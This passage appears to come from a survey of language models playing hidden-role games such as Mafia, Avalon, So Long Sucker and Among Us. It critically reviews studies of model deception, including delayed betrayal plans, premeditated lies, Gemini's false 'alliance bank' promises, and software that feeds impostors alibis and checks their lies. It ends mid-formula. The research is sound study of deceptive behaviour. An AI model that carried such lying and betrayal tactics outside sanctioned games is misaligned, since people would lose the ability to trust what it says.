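Both bounds assume that players ignore earlier clues. Karabag and colleagues also describe a better strategy that uses them. Take four players and 15 words. The first player names 12 words that include the secret, the second narrows these to 9, the third to 6 and the fourth to 3. The Chameleon has to drop three words as well, without knowing which are safe, so it drops the secret with probability 1/5 if it goes first, rising to 1/2 if it goes last. If it does, everyone else knows who it is, and they stop giving information. The Chameleon then knows that the secret is one of the three words it dropped,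 so it still has a one-in-three guess. If K = l(N + 1), the innocent side wins with a probability of at least

((ln(N + 1) + 0.4)/N) · ((l − 1)/l),

or about 33 percent in this example. Nobody plays like this at a table, but it proves that guarding the secret and finding the Chameleon are compatible to some extent.

The six models that Karabag and colleagues tested, all fairly large, fell far short of these figures. The players gave their clues and then voted without discussion. When GPT-5 (August 2025) played every role, the innocent side identified the Chameleon in 64 percent of games but won none of them, because every caught Chameleon guessed the secret. With each of the other five models playing against copies of itself, the innocent side won between 2 and 11 percent of games. All six would have done better by giving uninformative clues and voting for the first speaker.

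Telling the models to be cryptic didn't help much. When Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, July 2024) was given that instruction, caught Chameleons guessed correctly 68 percent of the time, down from 86. Karabag and colleagues then found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to how revealing it has been told to be, and shifted the activations along it. Correct guesses fell to 48 percent. The clues for Machu Picchu changed from "Inca", "Andes" and "Peru" to "Mountain", "Fog" and "Terrain". But the vaguer clues made the Chameleon harder to find. The innocent side identified it in 21 percent of games instead of 44, though its win rate rose from 6 to 11 percent.

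Without instructions, the model's activations sat near the middle of the scale from cryptic to revealing. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the model aimed for a balance but underestimated how much a listener could infer. This is plausible, and if so, the model is willing to keep a secret but misjudges the listener.

### Leaks in conversation

In SocialGym's version of Chameleon, players hold a discussion before the vote, so they can leak the secret word there as well as in their clues. Qwen3-1.7B's innocent players already leaked it in the clues, giving the secret word itself as a clue in every game. When the word was "sleet", all four of them said "sleet". Four of the other nine models also gave the secret word as a clue in some of their games.

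GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) never did, but they named the word during the discussion in 70 and 96 percent of their games, respectively. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one told the group that the clues "all point to rugby". When the clues hadn't revealed the word, caught Chameleons guessed it 63 percent of the time if someone had named it in the discussion and 15 percent if nobody had.

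Innocent players can give away the secret word when they justify a suspicion by explaining which clues fit it and which don't. The explanation is useful to their allies, but it also helps the Chameleon. The prompt never warned innocent players that the Chameleon reads their messages. They could have inferred this, since the rules list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, but one sentence of warning might have prevented many of these leaks.

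The 15 percent figure is also far below the rate in Karabag and colleagues' experiments, where caught Chameleons guessed the secret from the clues alone 71 to 100 percent of the time. Many of the guessers in SocialGym were small models, which probably explains part of the gap.

Among the ten models, those that were better at keeping the secret out of their messages also tended to score higher on FANToM, a test of tracking who knows what in a conversation. The correlations are 0.85 for Chameleon and 0.91 for Spyfall, compared with 0.34 to 0.51 for two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. This is consistent with the idea that guarding a secret depends on tracking what each listener knows, though ten models are a small sample.

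The leaks in Multicultural Spyfall also vary by model and language. When playing an innocent role, Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, July 2024) openly disclosed the secret in 17 percent of English games and 37 percent of Indonesian ones. The two Gemini models never did so in any language. Qwen3-8B kept the secret in every English game but gave it away in 9 percent of the Chinese ones, even though its developer trained it on a lot of Chinese text.

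Llama 3.1 8B reveals information it should keep secret, but it also withholds information it should share. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) studies Mini-Mafia, a four-player version of Mafia in which the detective always learns who the mafioso is on the first night, so the detective's only real task is to tell the remaining villager. In 70 percent of its games as the detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role, while GPT-5-mini revealed its role in the first round of discussion 99.8 percent of the time. Llama's mix of errors looks more like a failure to consider who needs to know what than like a general tendency to reveal too much.

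### GPT-4o and human players

Hiding a role is easier, and one study concludes that a model does it better than people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten copies of GPT-4o, two of them mafiosi. They compared these with 28 games that paid volunteers had played online for an earlier study. GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two suspects.

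| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafioso right | 52% | 59% |
| Same, guessing at random | 38% | 40% |
| Both mafiosi right | 8% | 13% |
| Same, guessing at random | 2% | 3% |

These figures are weak evidence that GPT-4o is the better deceiver. They cover 111 transcripts of model games and 87 of human games. With samples of that size, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the first row more than a third of the time. The uncertainty is even greater than this suggests, because each game appears up to four times, once for every day it lasted. On day 4, the order reverses (78 versus 63 percent), though with fewer than ten games on each side.

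The transcripts are also barely comparable. GPT-4o's messages average 110 words, compared with 6 for the humans'. The models also wrote more messages, so a typical model game has about 30,000 words and a typical human game about 430. Kao and colleagues argue that the extra text can't have overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more days of each game. But later days also add votes and deaths, which are useful evidence regardless of message length. The study does show that GPT-4o's mafiosi, like the human ones, were hard but not impossible to find.

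### How much depends on the detector

A model's record as a deceiver is hard to interpret without knowing which model was trying to detect it. In the Chameleon experiments, GPT-5 identified Chameleons played by GPT-5 in 64 percent of games, while Qwen3 32B identified them in 23 percent, about as often as random voting would.

In Resistance, Spies try to get onto missions and sabotage them. In SocialGym, Qwen2.5-3B (Alibaba, September 2024) has an Elo rating of 1050 as a Spy but only 603 on the Resistance side. GPT-5-mini has 1076 as a Spy and 1296 on the Resistance side. Taken at face value, the Spy ratings suggest that Qwen, a three-billion-parameter model, is almost as good a Spy as GPT-5-mini.

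But Qwen2.5-3B earned that rating against Resistance teams that were mostly bad at finding Spies. When choosing players for a mission, six of the ten models picked a team without Spies no more often than chance. Spies who keep getting picked can sabotage missions without having misled anyone. The rating does show that Qwen2.5-3B can follow the rules as a Spy and use the chances it gets. It did worse on the Resistance side, where it approved 22 percent of the teams that contained a Spy and only 7 percent of those that didn't.

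Elo takes the strength of opponents into account, but this helps only if some opponents respond to how well the Spy is hiding. Costa and Vicente's model of Mini-Mafia makes the problem precise. After the first night, three players remain: the mafioso, the detective who knows it, and a villager who has to decide whom to believe. The mafioso's chance of winning, p, follows

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(m − d))),

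where m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If v is zero, p is one half no matter how good or bad the mafioso is. Against a villager like that, an excellent liar and a hopeless one have the same record.

Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games among ten models, and the formula's errors on held-out pairings were 77 percent smaller than if it had always predicted 50 percent. The formula is less accurate when the mafioso is far stronger than the detective. The rankings also depend on the prompt, since deception scores under a much shorter prompt correlated only about 0.5 with the original scores.

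The raw results show how a better detector affects small models. Each number is how many of 100 games the mafioso won, with copies of one model playing the villager and the detective.

| Mafioso | Against Mistral 7B | Against GPT-5-mini | Against Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 54 | 30 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 45 | 30 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 35 | 30 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 48 | 43 | 15 |
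| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | 51 | 40 | 20 |

Against Mistral 7B, the small models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.1, as the formula predicts for a villager who can't tell the difference. Against Grok 3 Mini (xAI, 2025), the small models won only one or two games in a hundred. The larger models also did worse against it, but still had some chance of winning.

Large models can be weak detectors too. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini was right 86 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, May 2025), much more capable in most respects, was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Even GPT-5-mini could miss an obvious case. In one game that Costa and Vicente picked for its entertainment value, the detective accused a Mistral 7B mafioso, which responded by describing a dream about "a red rose and a moonlit grave". The GPT-5-mini villager still voted against the detective,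 and the mafioso lost only because the random tie-break went against it.

SocialGym's self-play results show the same dependence in Undercover. The four smallest models, all with four billion parameters or fewer, won 45 to 67 percent of their games as the Undercover side, while GPT-5-mini won 7 percent and GPT-4o won none. The small models won more often because they were worse at finding Undercover players, not because they were better at hiding. When they played on the majority side in the tournament, they voted for an Undercover player 38 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 to 44 percent for random votes and 99 percent for GPT-5-mini.

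Small models are easier to spot than large ones when both face the same opponents. In Multicultural Spyfall, votes converged on the spy more when Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B played that role than when a Gemini model did. Few opponents took advantage of this. More than a quarter of the Gemini models' wins as the innocent side came from voting out the spy, compared with 5 to 9 percent for the other four models.

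Longer games should make hiding harder if the other players use the evidence that accumulates. In SocialGym's Werewolves games, GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 73 percent of their votes for a werewolf on the first day and 86 percent on the second. Gemma3-4B's (Google, March 2025) villagers went from 42 percent to 16 percent. A small model can therefore hide its role for a while from players like Gemma3-4B, and perhaps for one short discussion from somewhat better players. It usually can't hide from a good detector, and it doesn't reliably keep a secret even when nobody is trying to extract it.

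## Choosing when to betray: plans that span several rounds

Hiding well is rarely enough to win a board-style game. Avalon's spies eventually have to sabotage missions, and waiting often helps them.

This kind of delayed sabotage requires planning as well as concealment. The spy has to work out which later mission will decide the game and accept losing an earlier one. Many messages later, it must still remember why it has been cooperating and notice when cooperation has stopped being useful. The right moment to betray always came just after round 3 in Apple-Banana, but in Avalon it depends on the team sizes, whom the others suspect, and what the spy's partner has already done.

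### Why a spy should let some missions succeed

The arithmetic is easiest in plain Resistance, which has no Merlin, with five players, two of them spies. The five missions need teams of two, three, two, three and three. We assume that the good players coordinate perfectly and know the spies' policy. We also assume that two spies on one team never both sabotage, since a second sabotage card would expose them.

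Suppose the spies sabotage every mission they can. There are ten possible pairs of spies among the five players. In three of these cases, the first team contains no spy, so mission 1 succeeds and proves that both members are good. The good side can then guarantee a win by sending the same two on mission 3 and adding a different third player to them on each of missions 2, 4 and 5, since one of those three must be good. In the other seven cases, mission 1 fails. The good side can fail only one more mission, so it gets two guesses at the only trio without a spy and is right in two of the seven. It therefore wins in five of the ten cases.

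If the spies instead let both two-person missions succeed and sabotage only the three-person ones, the good side gets two points but learns nothing from them, because those missions succeed no matter who goes. It needs one more point and has three guesses at which of the ten possible trios is the one without a spy, so it wins 30 percent of the time. Giving away two points therefore raises the spies' chances from 50 to 70 percent. No plan does better against ideal opponents, since Carminati and colleagues also calculate a 30 percent win rate for the good side under optimal play.

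*Solving Resistance* describes this plan while correcting Panchekha's earlier conclusion that spies should always sabotage. That conclusion came from a program Panchekha had written to solve the game. The program considered only one departure from constant sabotage at a time, but the better plan requires holding back more than once. A language model that judges each mission on its own could easily make the same mistake. Takala (2022), in *Vastarinta-pelin optimaalinen pelistrategia*, a Finnish thesis on the game, also compares the two policies and finds that spies who give up the first and third points win over 20 percent more games than aggressive ones.

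Waiting to betray is less effective against Merlin, who knows who the spies are regardless of how they behave. But Merlin has only one vote and can't explain it without risking assassination, so Merlin still has trouble keeping a trusted spy off a team.

### GPT-5.1 in Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran 188 games of Avalon in which copies of GPT-5.1 (OpenAI, November 2025) played every role. In most of them, the players remembered earlier games. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in the next game.

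One five-player game resembles the plan above. A spy called Eve went on missions 1 and 3, the two-person missions, and played "success" both times before sabotaging a later one. Assuming that both missions succeeded, mission 2 must have failed, since the good side would otherwise have won before Eve sabotaged anything. Eve's partner had therefore probably sabotaged mission 2 while Eve was earning trust. Waiting this long was risky, because the good side then led 2–1 and the spies had to win both remaining missions.

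Ellawela tested whether more reasoning makes such patience more common by running 18 five-player games at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Average thinking time per decision | Games in which spies passed early missions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 seconds | 0 of 6 |
| Medium | 37.5 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| High | 107 seconds | 4 of 6 |

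Ellawela's headline figures are that spies passed early missions in 75 percent of medium- and high-effort games (9 of 12) and 36 percent of low-effort games (27 of 76). The 36 percent comes from the study's other low-effort five-player games, not the six in the table. (The datasets seem to contain only 70 such games, so the 76 may include the six in the table, in which case the rate in the others was 39 percent.) Using the larger sample is more cautious, because the 0 out of 6 in the table was probably partly luck. If the true rate were 36 percent, a set of six games would have no early passes about 7 percent of the time.

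The games weren't independent, because the players carried their notes from one game to the next. If they had been, chance would produce a gap as large as 75 versus 36 percent only about 1 to 3 percent of the time. But a spy who reads that waiting worked last time may well wait again, so the five early passes at medium effort could be one idea repeated. Spies also don't always get the opportunity to betray, since a randomly chosen two-person team has no spy on it 30 percent of the time. Nothing suggests that more thinking helps beyond the medium level, even though the model thought almost three times as long at the high level.

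It's also unclear whether waiting helped the spies win. Ellawela doesn't break down wins by reasoning effort, but the assassination results imply them. The spies guess at Merlin only after the good side has won three missions, and they win the game if they are right. They had three or four guesses at each effort level and were right 67, 75 and 100 percent of the time, so they won five of the six low-effort games, five of the six medium ones and all six high-effort ones. They won by sabotage alone in three games at low effort, two at medium, and two or three at high. The samples are tiny, but there is no sign that the more patient spies were better at making missions fail.

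Trust does seem useful. In a separate series of 50 games with the same five players, Ellawela counted how often the players' notes described each of them favorably. The two with the best reputations by game 20 went on 46 percent more missions over the remaining games than the two with the worst. This is only a correlation, and the notes partly reflect who happened to draw good roles. Still, a spy who gets onto more missions has more chances to sabotage one. Some players saw the danger of relying on reputation, and one warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" because a trusted player might be a spy this time.

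### Telling a plan from a hesitation

Passing an early mission doesn't prove that a spy has a plan. The spy may be avoiding exposure on a team of two without having planned when to sabotage later. Two spies on the same team may each leave the sabotage to the other. GPT-5.1 was presumably also trained on strategy advice for Avalon, where waiting is a well-known tactic. However, the prompts told the spies to sabotage missions, which if anything pushed them towards acting early.

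Whenever a spy went on a mission, it was prompted for its reasons as well as its move. A count of how often spies mentioned a later mission in those reasons would be much better evidence of planning than the moves, which are all Ellawela reports.

An example in *M3-BENCH* (2026) shows why the reasons for a betrayal matter. Two models played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They knew when the game would end. One cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. According to its written reasoning, self-interest gradually became more important and overtook the wish to cooperate only as the end approached. Its moves alone would also fit a betrayal planned from the start. It sent friendly messages throughout but never clearly promised anything about the last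 round.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for planned deception on a larger scale. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played ten rounds of each of six games. In each round, five players each privately stated a plan, publicly announced a move, and then chose a move. A broken announcement counted as premeditated if the player had privately planned a different move and then made it. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, over 90 percent of the breaches were premeditated, compared with only 4.5 percent for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice.

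But these plans only covered the current round. A model that decides to lie and then lies a moment later has premeditated the lie, but it hasn't waited for the right time. Some of the lies had no obvious purpose. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama's players kept announcing that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

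Asking separately for a plan and an announcement might suggest that the two should differ. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* tried to rule this out with prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy, but still classified 29 percent of messages as deceptive, even among agents whose goals were fully aligned. So prompting probably doesn't explain all of the deception, though it may explain some of the premeditation.

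Coup provides a clearer example of planning over several turns. In this card game, players claim powers that their hidden cards may not give them, and anyone can challenge a claim. Imran had six models play 53 games. In one, an opponent of GPT-5 claimed to hold a Duke, which lets a player take three coins. GPT-5 counted the discarded cards and correctly put the chance that the claim was true at 75 percent. It didn't challenge the claim, because it could reach seven coins on its next turn and spend them to eliminate the opponent on the turn after. This is good planning, but GPT-5 wasn't deceiving anyone. Fifty-three games are too few to rank six models, especially since players could talk in only some of them.

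### So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, has no hidden roles, and only the players' intentions are secret. Each of the four players starts with the same number of chips in their own color. They play chips onto piles, and Jerade (2024) explains in *So Long Sucker* that the turns don't follow a fixed order. A player whose chip matches the one below it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips has to persuade someone to donate one or leave the game, and the last player left wins. It's hard to survive without allies, but only one player can win, so every alliance eventually has to end in betrayal, and playing well means choosing the right time to end it.

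Apart Research's *Deception Scales* covers 146 games played in January 2026 among Gemini 3 Flash (Google, December 2025), GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI, August 2025), Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) and Qwen3 32B (Alibaba, April 2025). Its main claim is that longer games reward strategic deception. GPT-OSS's share of wins falls from 67 percent in games with 3 chips per player (about 17 turns) to 10 percent in games with 7 chips (about 55 turns), while Gemini's rises from 9 to 90 percent.

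The games behind these figures differ in more than the number of chips, because players could send messages in the 7-chip games but not in the 3-chip games. The full results are below.

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
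| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

*SLS-Bench v1* describes its rankings as exploratory. It lists 43 games with 3 chips, 20 with 5 and 10 with 7, which add up to 73, so the total of 146 evidently consists of one silent set and one talking set of 73 games each. The first public write-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports 162 games because it includes 16 more in which Gemini played only against copies of itself.

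The reversal also holds in a fair comparison limited to the silent games, where Gemini's win rate rises from 9 to 70 percent and GPT-OSS's falls from 67 to 20 percent. Ten games is a very small sample, but chance would rarely produce a rise as large as Gemini's. The two changes are not independent, because only one player can win each game.

The silent games also undermine the conclusion about deception. Without messages, Gemini couldn't make false promises or talk anyone into an alliance. It could still mislead others through its moves, for example by sparing a player it meant to eliminate later. But Gemini had most of its advantage in the longer games even without messages, which suggests that planning mattered at least as much as manipulation.

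When the players could talk, Gemini sometimes deceived the others in a way that looks planned. It offered to keep other players' chips safe in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them once the board was clear, but later announced that the bank was closed. In another case, it wrote privately that it should ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly proposing to work with Yellow. In the 16 games against itself, it never mentioned a bank and instead coordinated with the other copies on taking turns.

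The private note came from a tool that let the models write down thoughts the other players couldn't see. Kimi used it 307 times, Qwen 116 times, Gemini 89 times and GPT-OSS never. Apart Research infers that GPT-OSS was "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, saying plausible things without keeping track of whether they were true. This doesn't follow, because GPT-OSS is a reasoning model and can think before it answers without using the tool. Kimi, which used the tool most, won only one of the 20 longest games.

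The other measures of deception are also questionable. Apart Research counts nine contradictions between GPT-OSS's private thoughts and its public statements, although the model recorded no private thoughts. The 237 "gaslighting phrases" attributed to Gemini are uses of four expressions, including "obviously" and "look at the board", that an honest player might use just as often.

Other games give a mixed picture of the same developers' models. The Decoder describes a Werewolf tournament in which GPT-OSS 120B came last of seven models and won 15 percent of its games, so it may really be weak in long social games. (In the same tournament, a werewolf sacrificed its own teammate to look more trustworthy, also accepting a loss now for an advantage later.) But Gemini models don't always do well in long games either. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative,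 Researchers Say* covers a study of repeated games in which they did relatively worse as games got longer, because an early betrayal could permanently cost them the opponent's trust. OpenAI's models, by contrast, became much less likely to defect near the end, when defecting is safest.

### People against the models

In January and February 2026, members of the public played So Long Sucker online, each against three models. People won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4 percent, according to the later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent. The write-up concludes that the models' deception works on other models but not on people.

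The results don't really show this. When a model captured a pile and could hurt someone, it targeted another model 86 percent of the time, compared with the 67 percent expected from a random choice with all four players still in the game. Because the models mostly hurt one another, a person could win by staying out of their conflicts, without detecting any lies.

The apparent collapse in Gemini's win rate, from 70 percent against other models to 3.7 percent against people, is largely arithmetic. Each game with people included three models, which together won 11.6 percent of the games, so the average model won just under 4 percent. Gemini 3 Flash was about average. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best record in *SLS-Bench v1*, at 9.8 percent over only 51 games, just ahead of Qwen3 32B at 9.4 percent. People rarely attacked Qwen, which may have helped it.

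We also don't know how the unfinished games would have ended. Someone played at least one turn in 3,505 sessions but finished only 605. According to the write-up, the person had already been eliminated in just 0.7 percent of the abandoned games. But 98 percent of the abandoned games stopped before anyone was eliminated, and a player can be in serious trouble before the first elimination. If people would have lost every abandoned game, their overall win rate would have been 15 percent. That assumption is far too pessimistic, but it shows how much the 88.4 percent win rate depends on which players finished.

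### The Jester

A werewolf normally benefits when the group votes out anyone who isn't a werewolf. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds an exception, the Jester. If the group votes out the Jester, the Jester wins and everyone else loses. The werewolves therefore have to think about what happens after the vote, as well as whom the group suspects.

Each game had six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester, and one model controlled all ten players. GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025), DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek, August 2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, December 2024) played 20 games each. In half the games, the Jester could read lessons that the model had written after earlier games.

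The Jester won 55 percent of the 60 games, the villagers 37 percent and the werewolves 8 percent. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 7 of 10 games without the lessons and 6 of 10 with them. The other two models' werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 20 to 40 percent of their games. The prompt had warned the werewolves that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

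Voting for the Jester helps a werewolf blend in with the village, which suspects the Jester, but if the vote succeeds, the werewolves lose immediately and have no further use for their cover. GPT-4o-mini made a similar mistake in Apple-Banana when it kept voting Apple to avoid suspicion after the last elimination vote. Two werewolves can't always save the Jester, because the villagers and the doctor usually have enough votes without them, but adding their own votes could only make the loss more likely.

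Mittal thinks the werewolves couldn't tell who the Jester was. Another model read the transcripts and identified the Jester correctly in 25 percent of its guesses, no better than chance, and it did no better from a werewolf's point of view. But the werewolves have an easier problem, because they already know who the werewolves are. The other players rated Jesters and werewolves as about equally suspicious, and both as much more suspicious than villagers or the doctor. The werewolves could therefore have inferred that a strongly suspected player who isn't a werewolf is probably the Jester, but apparently they didn't.

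Mittal also ran GPT-4.1 without a Jester, and the villagers won all 11 games, so the Jester clearly confuses them. This control reveals little about the werewolves, because they almost never won with or without the Jester and may be poor planners even in the ordinary game.

A rerun with shuffled roles rules out the possibility that the werewolves were biased against a particular name, since the Jester had the same name in all the main games. In the rerun, which had about 30 games per condition, GPT-4.1's werewolves voted against the Jester on the first day even more often, in 93 percent of the games with lessons. GPT-4.1 answers without a separate reasoning stage, so a comparison like Ellawela's, with one newer model at several levels of reasoning effort, would help show whether more thinking prevents this mistake.

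## Keeping track of the game and of one's own lies

Lying well over a whole game depends on state tracking, or keeping a correct running record of what has happened, who knows what and what one has claimed. A traitor who chooses the right moment to betray the group gains little if they then give the wrong answer when someone asks where they were. Claude Sonnet 4.5's one game of Secret Hitler ended in such a failure, when a player gave away crucial information because it thought the game was over.

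An innocent player only needs to keep track of what happened, but a liar must also keep track of everything they have claimed, since a story that changes between meetings looks suspicious. The liar also needs to know what each listener could have seen.

The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of this idea to a 1983 study of children by Wimmer and Perner, in which deceiving someone means treating their false belief as a step in one's own plan. Larger models such as GPT-4 can do this in short test scenarios, while an older version of GPT-3 failed even in simple ones. These scenarios usually involve one listener and one false belief, whereas a hidden-role game has several listeners whose beliefs change each time anyone moves or speaks.

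### An alibi in Among Us

Among Us shows the problem clearly because the other players can use its map to check a claim about where someone was. Suppose there are five players and Red is the impostor. Each player sees only the others in the same room. Storage lies between Admin and Electrical.

| Time | Where Red really is | Who sees Red | What Red should claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cafeteria | Everyone | Cafeteria |
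| 2 | Admin | Green | Admin |
| 3 | Storage | Nobody | Storage |
| 4 | Electrical, killing Blue | Only Blue | Storage |
| 5 | Storage | Yellow, who has just come in | Storage |

At time 6, Yellow walks into Electrical, finds the body and calls a meeting.

Red's best lie changes a single entry. Red claims to have been doing a task in Storage from time 3 to time 5. This agrees with what Yellow saw at time 5 and with what Green saw, because Red did leave Admin after time 2. Only Green or White could contradict it, and only if one of them passed through Storage at time 4.

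Now suppose Red claims to have been in Admin at time 4. If Green stayed in Admin, Green knows this is false, even though it sounds just as innocent and Red was there a little earlier. Claiming MedBay would be even worse, because Yellow saw Red in Storage at time 5 and MedBay isn't next to Storage. Yellow can tell from the map that nobody could make that walk in time, without having been near MedBay.

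Red also has to remember the lie. If someone dies later and the group returns to the first murder, Red has to say "Storage" again, even though Red remembers being in Electrical at time 4.

If innocent players never get their own movements wrong, one wrong room can be enough to show listeners that a player is guilty. In the Bayes' rule formula from the first section, i is then zero, and the probability of guilt rises to 1. But language models very often name rooms they were never in, even when they are innocent, so a wrong room is much weaker evidence.

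### Invented movements, hearsay and confessions

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, provides the most detailed evidence. It introduces AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us with 14 rooms, five to seven players and one or two impostors. At each meeting the players talk for three rounds and then vote. Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models, 1,920 of them in self-play and 6,798 in cross-play.

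AmongUs-X builds on an older simulator in which players kept track of the game so poorly that it obscured the rest of their behavior. Players regularly referred to rooms they had never visited. They also mistook hearsay for observation, so a player who had heard that Player 3 used a vent might claim to have seen it. Impostors confessed to murders, mentioned the room where they had killed someone, or did nothing when challenged. Mirakhor doesn't count the confessions, so it's hard to know how common they were.

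*Lies We Can See*, a study of Among Us in the video game Minecraft, contains an especially clear confession. When another player said James was dead, the model playing James, Qwen3.5-9B (Alibaba, February 2026), called this absurd and replied, "I am James, I am the Imposter". An innocent player could also have said the first half, but the second half revealed the model's role. In other games the same model described itself as "pretending to work on a mission".

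These confessions make sense if models answer by continuing a text. An impostor's prompt contains the true record, including its role and the place of the murder. When another player asks where the impostor was, the true answer fits the prompt best. To lie, the model has to avoid that answer and give one that fits only the claimed record. Nobody has shown that this happens inside the models, but it would explain why an impostor can defend itself fluently and confess in the same sentence.

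### What a better memory changes

Mirakhor compared three kinds of memory and measured how often crewmates' statements in meetings contained hallucinated claims.

| Memory | Statements with hallucinated claims | Statements that parrot earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Free-form notes | 64.5% | 24.6% |
| Structured memory | 7.8% | 8.4% |

Surprisingly, free-form notes don't reduce hallucinations at all. One likely reason is that the model keeps rewriting its notes, so mistakes build up. If each rewrite had a 95 percent chance of keeping a given fact intact, the fact would have about an even chance of surviving 14 rewrites. The games last up to 20 to 40 steps. A false entry is also worse than a missing one, because the model can't later tell it from a true one.

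The structured memory is a form of at most 80 words that the model fills in after every move. A crewmate records its current room and who is there, the rooms it has visited and when, how suspicious each player is, its current task, and any crimes it has witnessed. For an impostor, the last entry is instead the room it will claim to have been in, the player it wants to frame, and its next victim. The software saves the form and adds it to the prompt on the next turn.

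The software also keeps a log of where each player was and whom they saw. The prompt separates this log from the meeting transcript, which it labels unverified hearsay. Players may say "I was in Admin" only if the log shows them there.

The form is so short that a lack of space for facts can't be the only cause of these failures. The models had trouble choosing which facts to keep and keeping them correct. The same applies to a liar's second record, which takes up one entry on the form in AmongUs-X.

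The improvement is partly due to a program called a validator, however, which scores each statement before it reaches the other players. It subtracts 100 points if the speaker claims to have been in a room that the log doesn't show them visiting. If the total is negative, the model has to try again, up to twice. With the validator off, crewmates' hallucination rate was 26.3 percent, and claims that presented hearsay as observation rose from 0.4 to 2.8 percent. The 7.8 percent rate therefore reflects both a good record of the game and a validator that rejects many of the model's remaining mistakes.

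The software gives impostors more help. After each murder, it picks a room that the impostor can claim to have been in. The room isn't next to the scene, and the impostor could plausibly have had a task there. At meetings, the software also offers three lies: a safe alibi, a story that frames someone else, and a false claim to have seen the victim alive elsewhere. The model chooses one and defends it. The validator subtracts 50 points if the impostor confesses or places itself at the scene.

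With the validator on, 54.6 percent of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, up from 17.8 percent with it off. The menu of prepared alibis was apparently available in both cases, so the models seem to have made little use of it until the validator started rejecting their worst statements.

The prepared alibis may not be very good either. In the example above, the software would avoid the rooms next to Electrical, including Storage, which was Red's best option. It could pick MedBay, and Yellow would know that was a lie. Mirakhor writes that the lies reflect the state of the game but doesn't describe any check against what each witness saw. If there is none, the software keeps the first two of the liar's records but not the third.

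### Losing track in Minecraft

The Minecraft study, MineAmongUs, provides separate evidence that models need help keeping track of the game. Each game has eight players, two of them impostors. The models receive pictures of what their character sees, along with some text. When impostors had only their own view and no list of where they had last seen other players, they made no kills in ten games.

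*Lies We Can See* breaks this down for GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI, April 2025), with five games per condition.

| What the impostor receives | Kills per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Own view only | 0.0 | 0% |
| Own view, plus remembered positions within 36 blocks | 2.0 | 0% |
| Own view, plus remembered positions on the whole map | 3.0 | 40% |
| Remembered positions on the whole map, no pictures | 0.2 | 0% |

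Impostors that could see only their own view kept losing their targets. When a target walked around a corner, the impostor lost track of it by the next step and went back to exploring. This is consistent with the other benchmarks that *Lies We Can See* cites, in which models that process images have trouble following positions over time.

But the lists of positions also include players behind walls, whom the impostor couldn't have seen, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from better memory. Each condition also had only five games, although the difference between no kills and two or three per game is hard to attribute to luck.

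A larger test of 192 games found that more elaborate memory doesn't necessarily help. In half of the games, the impostors had a plain log of recent steps. In the other half, a second call to a language model kept an updated set of beliefs about every player. Impostors with the plain log did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Together with Mirakhor's results, this suggests that the accuracy of the record matters more than how elaborate it is. In AmongUs-X, the software checked what players said against a log that couldn't be wrong, while in Minecraft the model that updated the beliefs could make the same mistakes as the player.

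### Did anyone believe the lies?

A consistent alibi is only useful if it changes what the listeners believe. Most studies infer whether it did from who won, but an impostor can also win by killing quickly or running out the clock. Before and after each discussion, Mirakhor instead asked every player how likely each of the others was to be an impostor.

The resulting measure is deceptive efficacy, which is how far discussion lowers the innocent players' belief that the deceiver is guilty. For impostor i,

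ΔS = (1/n) · Σ (b_before − b_after),

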